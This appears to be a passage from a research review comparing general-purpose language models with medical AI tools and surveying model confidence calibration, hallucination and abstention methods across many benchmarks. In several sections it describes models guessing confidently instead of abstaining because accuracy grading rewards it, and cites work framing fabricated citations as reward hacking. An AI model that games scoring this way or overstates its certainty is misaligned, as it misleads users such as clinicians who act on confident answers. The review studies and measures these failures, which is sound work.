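*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* in June. They compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on open-ended health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

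Peer reviewers objected that the general models may have been trained on the benchmark answers. The researchers then added 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing their source, with three physicians grading each answer. The general models again did better.

Both companies rejected the results. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce because the researchers had published only some of the questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the benchmarks were contaminated and the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked to use its system to power an in-house medical AI and it had refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal requires. The study appears to have drawn at least one academic reply, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions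 of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*, which is listed in the references of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users, again without knowing which system had written which answer. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 15%.

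This study also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers work for it. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey. The ratings also reflect more than accuracy, since every system scored higher on "accuracy" when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality, which the physicians in the main analysis judged without seeing the citations.

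Some of these concerns have partial answers. OpenEvidence also led among physicians who had no account with it, and on questions from the public benchmark HealthBench, where its accuracy lead was smaller, at 14 points. Feng and colleagues suggest that where the questions came from may explain part of the conflict, because Oermann's team drew its questions from a hospital's ChatGPT system. Doctors may take different problems to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

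Neither study shows much about how the systems compare on questions with precise answers. Feng and colleagues measured preference, which has no answer key. The licensing questions do have one, but those scores are already out of date. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the new model, Darwin, got 100% on MedQA, the benchmark of such questions. A general model scored 97%, so the exam can hardly rank the two any more. Neither study recorded how confident the systems were in their answers.

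### What decides the winner

Labelled examples matter most when the answers follow the annotators' own conventions. A definition in the prompt is enough for a relation such as binding, which has a meaning outside the dataset. Labels such as Association, a "moderate" link or a private list of 51 subcategories need more than a definition, because only examples show how the annotators applied them. Anyone planning to use a general model on such a task should expect to supply examples or rewrite the categories.

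General models have an advantage on rare classes, because a model trained for the task may have too few cases to learn from. PubMedBERT, for example, found none of the 13 conversions. The lack of cases also makes the test least reliable for these classes, which may be the ones that matter most, such as a fatal side effect.

The strength of the general model can matter more than the choice between prompting and training. On the SNP sentences, prompted models scored from 0.62 to 0.89, a wider spread than most gaps between general and trained models in these studies. Most of the general models that did worse than trained models are well behind today's best, so their results are weak evidence about current frontier models. The spin study used models with at most 8 billion parameters, the article study used Llama 3.1 and the small versions of GPT-4.1, and the security study used commercial models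 from 2025. The BioREDirect models are newer but only medium-sized. o1 is also old, but it nearly tied with the best trained model, which favours general models because o1's successors are stronger.

There is much less evidence on calibration. Only the MIR study measured ECE and AUROC for both a general model and a specialist, and its specialist was a model tuned to medicine, not a classifier trained for one task. No study here compared the errors that remained after a general model and a task-specific one had both withheld their doubtful answers. Mraz and colleagues mention filtering out low-confidence predictions by token probability, but only as a possible next step.

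## How well the confidence of current models matches their accuracy

Several groups have put the same questions to many general models and recorded a confidence for each answer. Calibration varies widely between models and, for a single model, between sets of questions. Newer models have since replaced the latest ones in these surveys, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the newest models, the best evidence comes from a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but records no numerical confidence.

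### Fifteen models and a volunteer

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen commercial models on 200 four-option questions, written for the test and kept private. The set has 50 questions of each of four types: spatial puzzles, multi-step arithmetic, recall of a particular word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Each model gave a letter and a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prompt explained that 25 means a random guess. Each model answered the full set three times. One volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

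The table shows ten of the sixteen results. The fourth column is ȳ(1 − ȳ), the Brier score the same answers would get if each had a confidence equal to the overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier | Brier with a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
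| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, but Opus 4.6 gave more informative confidences, which improved on the constant by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidences were no better than the constant, and Flash-Lite's were worse. Flash-Lite's confidences were either near 25 or between 80 and 100 and had little to do with whether the answer was right, so a user would do better to ignore them and assume that any answer has about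 a 55% chance of being right.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning both improve calibration. In each family, the larger model of a generation did have the lower Brier score. But a more accurate model tends to get a lower Brier score even if its confidences are no better, and on ECE the larger Opus 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4.5. The evidence on reasoning effort is thinner still. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, with standard deviations of up to 0.016 between runs, and its ECE hardly changed. Nor does a later release guarantee anything, since Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test.

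On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right far more often than that. Presumably some options were likelier than others, since some kiosk colours are more common, and the models picked the likely ones without raising their confidence to match. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider such underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses. It leads a system to withhold answers it could have released, and a specialist then has to spend time on them.

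The volunteer's result is impressive but hard to interpret. It comes from one person, who could look things up, and the published accuracies for the four types (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not 70.5%, so at least one figure must be wrong. The design of the test also helped, because its questions divide more clearly into answerable and unanswerable ones than questions in a clinic do. If the published accuracies are taken at face value, someone who recognised only the type of each question, and gave the average accuracy for that type as their confidence, would get a Brier score of about 0.157, which is about half of the improvement from 0.208 to 0.105.

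### Confidence that hardly moves

Calibration measured on one test may be a poor guide to calibration on another. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. The models reasoned briefly and then stated a probability for each option, or for their single answer on true-or-false questions. On average they were 88% confident and 79% accurate. Pooling the published results for each set gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, the same nine-point gap.

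That average hides large differences. The table shows mean confidence followed by accuracy for three of the models.

| Question set | GPT-o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 83 / 98 | 95 / 98 | 95 / 95 |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 76 / 98 | 93 / 99 | 86 / 92 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 83 / 86 | 99 / 85 | 91 / 79 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 82 / 97 | 98 / 97 | 90 / 38 |

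Llama's confidence stayed between 86% and 95% while its accuracy ranged from 95% down to 38%. A hospital that had tested it only on school science would have found that its average confidence matched its accuracy exactly. GPT-o3 was underconfident, with a confidence of around 80% whether it was right 86% or 98% of the time. On the logic puzzles, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.57 for the smallest Llama model.

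Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people, who are more overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easy ones. They call it the hard–easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence is noisy and responds only weakly to difficulty, accuracy will fall faster than confidence as questions get harder.

To vary difficulty and nothing else, Michael and colleagues built a sixth set called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a guess k and a margin r it is

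p = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i given the age already reached, and qᵢ the chance of dying at that age. Each stated confidence can therefore be compared with a known probability instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome. With a margin of one year, the models were 34% confident on average and the true probability was under 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 81% confident and the true probability was 92%.

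The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the six chat models. Some of this advantage came from recall of the life tables, which are public. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard–easy effect remained after Michael and colleagues removed every answer that showed signs of this recall, although this left only 35 to 45 answers for three of the reasoning models.

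Two choices in the analysis may have affected the results. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model answered "maybe" or said it wasn't sure, and these may have been among the more honest responses. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in the required format, which cut the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### A false warning and a missing answer

In medicine, a natural worry is how models handle cases with missing information. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, which is based on Indian medical entrance exams. In the first experiment, the researchers added notes of increasing severity to the prompt, the mildest of which warned that some clinical details might be incomplete. In the second, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine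 the correct answer". They did not remove any details from the cases in either experiment. Each model stated its confidence in its choice, and the researchers counted a wrong answer as unsafe if that confidence was above 0.8.

| Model | Accuracy, no note | Mean confidence | Unsafe errors / all errors | Abstained, right option removed | Unsafe errors, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
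| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.81 | 17 / 86 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.91 | 90 / 108 | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.90 | 124 / 147 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 0.91 | 111 / 125 | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 0.99 | 249 / 251 | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident both without a note and with each of the three notes, while the other four models were overconfident throughout. GPT-5 gave high confidence for only a fifth of its wrong answers, compared with five sixths for GPT-4o and nearly all for Mistral.

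Tahermazandarani and colleagues also fault the models for not becoming less confident as the notes grew stronger. That criticism seems unfair. Contrary to the notes, nothing was missing, and accuracy barely changed, so a model was right to keep the same confidence.

The second experiment was a harder test, and GPT-5 did badly on it. It correctly abstained only 19% of the time and otherwise chose one of the remaining wrong options. The wording of the new option may partly explain this. The case still contained enough information to find the answer, but the answer had been removed from the options, so "none of these" would have been the accurate reply. Even so, GPT-5's average confidence of 0.69 was far too high for its accuracy.

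The two ways of scoring this experiment also rank the models' safety differently. GPT-5 had a worse ECE than GPT-4o (0.600 against 0.486) but made fewer than half as many unsafe errors, so someone who acts only on confident answers would prefer GPT-5.

### The top of the scale

In high-stakes use, the answers that people act on without checking are the ones with the highest confidence. If a mistake is 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, the release threshold is 0.95, and only the accuracy of answers above it determines the harm. ECE can hide errors among those answers. Consider two systems with 1,000 answers each:

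| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers at confidence 0.98 | 176 right | 196 right |
| 800 answers at confidence 0.70 | 560 right | 480 right |
| Accuracy | 73.6% | 67.6% |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.191 | 0.204 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answers released at 0.95 | 24 | 4 |
| Points, at 1 per right answer and −19 per wrong one | −280 | +120 |

System A is more accurate than System B, with a quarter of the calibration error and a better Brier score, but it releases six times as many wrong answers. Its only fault is a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy in a fifth of its answers, but those are the answers that reach the patient. System B's errors are mostly in the 0.70 group, which nobody releases. System B has the better AUROC here, but AUROC, like the other measures, covers the whole confidence scale and could miss a fault of this kind.

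In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models each try to fill gaps in 200 equational proofs, where each step replaces part of an expression with something equal to it. The gaps averaged about 12 steps, and a program checked the results, so there was no doubt about which were right. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95.

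| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Error in the top band | Largest error in any band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 have the same expected calibration error (ECE). Gemini is much more accurate overall, but GPT-5.2 is more accurate in the top confidence band. Gemini's calibration error there is 0.12, which must be overconfidence because underconfidence would put its accuracy above 1 (0.95 + 0.12). Its proofs in that band were therefore right about 83% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% for GPT-5.2. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 19, Gemini would lose an average of 2.4 points per proof in this band, and GPT-5.2 would roughly break even.

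All the other models had an ECE above 0.2, and almost all of them had their worst calibration errors at confidence levels 4 and 5. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly declared about 150 of the gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4. Models that made this mistake often treated the difficulty of the problem as evidence that no solution existed. The exact size of the calibration errors depends on how confidence levels are converted to probabilities. The prompt described level 5 as perfect confidence, but the researchers counted it as 0.95. Counting it as 1 would make the overconfidence slightly worse.

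The largest error in any band is a poor substitute for the error in the top band. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that this measure is very sensitive to small groups. For example, a band containing only one proof, rated at level 4 and wrong, would produce Gemini's 0.75. It is better to choose the band in advance, based on the intended threshold, and report how many answers it contains.

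The direction of the error also matters. Laya, a model that makes decisions of fixed types instead of chatting, had an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767 in the tests of *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026). Its ECE was 0.214, but every group of answers was underconfident, so the error caused unnecessary referrals rather than hidden mistakes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes the more dangerous case, in which average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.027 because underconfidence on some types of question offset overconfidence on others. In one group of 270 items, 240 had a confidence above 0.8, and for those, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.23. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would not have avoided the problem.

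In some of the other surveys, the top band can be estimated from averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence on the true-or-false questions was over 99%, so nearly all of its answers must have been near the top of the scale, yet 15% of its answers were wrong by the answer key. Flaws in the questions or the key may explain part of that 15%. All five reasoning models scored between 83% and 86% on this set, as one would expect if some questions were ambiguous or mislabelled. An answer key with errors in 3% of questions is good enough to rank models, but not to check whether answers given at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

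### When a wrong answer loses points

Researchers can also test whether a model recognises its limits by letting it decline to answer and penalising wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) did this in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark they built for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its 6,000 questions each have a short exact answer and cover 42 topics in fields including law, health and engineering. The models work without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

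Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of responses of each kind. The benchmark reports

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The second formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not all questions. It measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. The table gives four examples, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published, rounded figures. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models could already answer.

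| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 set | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 set | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 set | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.1, even though it was tested on a harder set of questions and gave well under half as many wrong answers. As a model learns more, it fails fewer questions, so a few wrong guesses make up a larger share of its failures. Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate in the table but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Users need to know the selective risk, which for Fable 5.2 is 12% to 13%, depending on how many of the remaining responses were partial answers.

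A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer the rest. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. On the current version, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by another very small model with 8%.

Progress on the benchmark has been fast. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above 0, which is the score for refusing every question. The highest accuracy was 39%. Artificial Analysis later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5 on the original set, and Fable 5.2 now reaches 79% on the harder set. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the improvement, since scores on the published and secret questions differ by only 0.2 points on average.

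However, the net score is too lenient for high-stakes use. It subtracts one point for a mistake, which corresponds to a threshold t of 0.5. If it subtracted 19 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12 × 19 = −149 per hundred questions, and a model that never answered would score 0. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the prompt stated that penalty, but the benchmark doesn't test this. It records one decision per question and no confidence, so it gives a single point on the risk–coverage curve.

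Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. If the two parts are added, a model with Fable 5.2's results would score slightly lower if it correctly answered one more question in 100 instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14.

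### What developers publish

Developers' own documents add little evidence on calibration. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, as in AA-Omniscience, the extra answers were wrong slightly more often than right. These results don't measure calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that OpenAI published figures showing how training on human feedback affected GPT-4's calibration, but that later releases did not include such figures.

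They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, much like missing training settings. Two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them reports low confidence when it is wrong. Researchers also depend on calibration because they use language models to grade other models and write training data, and a confident mistake in either task directly affects the next result.

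Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concede difficulties besides the effects of grouping and prompt wording. Stated confidence reflects both what a model can detect about its own uncertainty and how well it puts that into words. For long free-form answers, there is no agreed definition of confidence or correctness. They recommend starting with the many tasks where answers are plainly right or wrong, and always naming the kind of confidence used. The score is still worth publishing despite these difficulties, but they are a reason to publish the prompt and the grouping with it.

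The hard–easy effect is a more serious objection, because a good calibration score on one set of questions may not carry over to harder ones. Llama 3.1 70B would have had an excellent score on school science and a terrible one on logic puzzles. A developer who reported only the science score would mislead a hospital more than one who reported neither.

Refitting can often correct a bad confidence scale, but it cannot correct poor discrimination. This is a reason to report AUROC, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider less useful for deployment than calibration. Ranking by ECE alone would put System A above System B. Developers could avoid that by also reporting how many answers had a confidence above 0.95 and how many of those were wrong, which requires no new data.

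## Experiments on withholding doubtful answers

Even a good confidence score prevents harm only if the system withholds answers when the score is low. General models often guess when they could abstain, and one influential explanation is the way researchers grade them.

### Why guessing pays

The argument first appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* with a new experiment. The argument starts with base models. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones in an even mix. Any language model can do the simpler task by accepting statements whose probability is above a cut-off. They prove that

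error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in telling) − V/E − δ,

where V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong responses and δ is a calibration gap that text prediction should make small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny. A model can't recognise a birthday that its training text never mentioned, so it will also get such birthdays wrong when it writes them. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in that text was true.

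Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that answer, so guessing raises a model's score. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, which favours models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6% of answers right against 16.0%. However, o4-mini got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it usually abstained.

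Kalai and colleagues still propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, and now call this an open rubric. They also want existing leaderboards to adopt it, since few people look at separate hallucination tests. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. With a prompt stating that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, and o4-mini's was 20.2%.

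### Stating the penalty, and checking for agreement

The *Nature* experiment tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The table gives accuracy without a stated penalty, and the net score (right minus wrong answers per 100 questions) under four conditions.

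| Model | Accuracy without / with check | Net score, neither | Penalty stated | Check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 61% | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 42% | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 36% | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 34% | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every net score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty also helped every model, though it helped Gemini and GPT-5 less than the check did. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

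Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard wins under an open rubric when wrong answers carry no penalty. That result is less informative because they used a different safeguard there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

### Replies to the argument

A system that can't answer every question correctly can still abstain, which answers the objection that errors are unavoidable however responses are graded. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a trivial program that never hallucinates: it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

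A more practical reply is that leaderboards are only one source of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to language models used as graders and to training on human feedback, where people often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. New leaderboard rules would change neither. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the original analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them empirically. The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini doesn't separate them either, since the models differ in much more than their incentives.

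Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a model that abstains only when told of one would still guess in ordinary use. Stating a penalty also helps only if the model acts on it, and some models barely do.

### Retraining the model or training a selector

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to retrain the model to give either a short answer or "IDK". In the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector to decide which of its answers to release. They scored both with the reward rule given earlier, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, where the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.9 and 5.7 times the reward for a right one.

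The selector is a second copy of the model with a small set of adjustable weights. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The selector learned from these 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer matched the answer key, and Platt scaling on another 500 questions turned its output into a probability. The baseline filter used the original model's P(True), rescaled on the same 500 questions. The selector and the filter rated the same answers to 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and to 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

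The table averages coverage and points over the two thresholds and pools the errors.

| System | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
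| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector on average released more answers than the filter and made fewer errors. Its lead of 1.83 points has a 99% interval of 1.04 to 2.59, and it led with all three random seeds. Nearly all the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, 0.85, where the filter released just two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9% and got 11.3% of those wrong. At the 0.65 threshold, coverage was almost the same (about 41% against 40%), but selective risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

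The extra labels alone don't explain the gain. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 examples only to refit the scale of P(True), the result was no better than the original filter. The selector had learned which kinds of questions and answers go wrong, information that rescaling a single number cannot add.

The reinforcement-learning results are inconclusive. Terven and colleagues ran four variants with three seeds each, varying the number of sampled responses compared at once, the number of thresholds per question, and whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt. Making the reward follow the threshold produced the largest average gain, 3.6 points, but the results for the three seeds were +5.1, +7.5 and −1.9, and the 99% interval runs from −2.2 to 8.4. The intervals for the other two comparisons also include zero.

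A weakness in the training signal may be part of the reason. The method subtracts the average reward of the other sampled responses from each reward. If all eight responses are answers, raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.2, and the subtraction cancels the change. The model can learn how bad a mistake is only from groups that also contain an abstention. Coverage on TriviaQA fell by only 2 points between the two thresholds, whether or not the reward depended on the threshold. Each run also used only 504 questions, so longer training or a different recipe could well do better.

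The threshold had almost no effect on the original model. On 200 TriviaQA questions, it answered 78% when the prompt required more than 60% confidence and 75% when the prompt required 95%. About 43% to 45% of its answers were wrong across the thresholds. For a model like this, an open rubric would reveal the overconfidence but not reduce it.

### A better ranking that still lost points

On NQ-Open, the selector ranked answers much better than the filter (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648) and had a better Brier score (0.172 against 0.237). Yet it lost 1.2 points per 100 questions, whereas never answering would have lost none.

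These results are compatible because AUROC compares NQ-Open answers only with one another, while the release rule compares each answer with a fixed number. The selector's scale came from TriviaQA, and nobody refitted it for the new questions, on which the original model was wrong far more often. At 0.65 the selector released 14.7% of answers, and only 54.3% of those were right. With the formula from earlier, the reward per question is

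0.147 × (0.543 − 0.65) = −0.016.

At 0.85, the selector released 4.3% of answers, and 66.2% of those were right. The P(True) filter released only one answer, which was wrong. It ranked answers less well than the selector but lost fewer points because it released so few.

Refitting the scale on labelled NQ-Open questions would probably prevent most of these losses, but it might not make the selector useful at strict thresholds. On a panel of 200 NQ-Open questions, selective risk was 39% at a threshold of 0.60, 35% at 0.75, 36% at 0.85 and 38.5% at 0.90. At 0.95 it was 67%, but the three seeds together released only three answers. If even the answers the selector scores highest are right no more than about two-thirds of the time, a calibrated scale would make it withhold nearly everything at 0.85. These samples are small, though, and some correct answers may have been graded as wrong.

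### What the grading audit can and can't say

A reviewer checked Terven and colleagues' exact-match grading on 150 responses, half from each set of questions. The reviewer confirmed all 64 responses marked right and all 24 abstentions. Of the 62 marked wrong, the reviewer judged 40 to be right, 19 wrong and three unclear.

About two thirds of the marked errors in the sample were actually correct answers, but this share can't be applied to all marked errors because the sample was stratified. The researchers drew set numbers of responses from groups defined by the automatic mark and by which filters had released the answer. Suppose a test has 900 marked errors that every filter withheld, of which 10% are actually correct, and 100 on which the filters disagreed, of which 60% are actually correct. A sample of 30 from each group would contain about 21 correct answers (3 and 18), or 35%, while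 the true share is 150 in 1,000, or 15%. An estimate for the whole test would need to weight each group by its size.

Correcting the grading errors found in the audit reduced the selector's lead on TriviaQA from 1.83 points to 1.80. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's score from −1.2 to −0.4, with an interval from −1.5 to 0.6, so the selector may have roughly broken even there. The reviewer could see the accepted answers and the labels ChatGPT had proposed, and nobody reviewed the remaining responses, so a full regrading could change the results further.

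### Changing only the prompt

Users who can't train a model can still change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt to request a confidence with each answer, state the payoffs (in the main test, +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and list five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. When the model abstained, the researchers made it guess, which let them count how many right answers it had withheld.

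The table shows results on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The third method ranks answers by stated confidence and releases the same share as I-CALM.

| Prompt or method | GPT-5 mini: coverage, selective risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97%, 53% | 100%, 44% | 96%, 68% |
| "Say I don't know if unsure" | 29%, 22% | 70%, 33% | 0.2%, 12% |
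| Threshold on stated confidence | 56%, 32% | 71%, 33% | 45%, 57% |
| I-CALM | 56%, 36% | 71%, 32% | 45%, 52% |

I-CALM withheld 64% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. Zong and colleagues summarise such results by the difference between the two shares. They report that I-CALM improved this difference by 28.7% on average compared with a threshold on stated confidence. But the difference fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini, while it rose by 16% for Gemini and by 78% for Llama, by far the oldest of the three models. For the two newer models, a simple threshold did about as well as I-CALM.

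I-CALM looks worse when scored by the announced payoffs. A model that always abstains earns 40 points per 100 questions, while GPT-5 mini earned about 34 with I-CALM. Answering scores better than abstaining only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right, and the model's released answers were right 64.5% of the time. The plain instruction to admit ignorance would have earned about 45, so its extra caution was worthwhile under these payoffs, although Zong and colleagues call its low coverage impractical.

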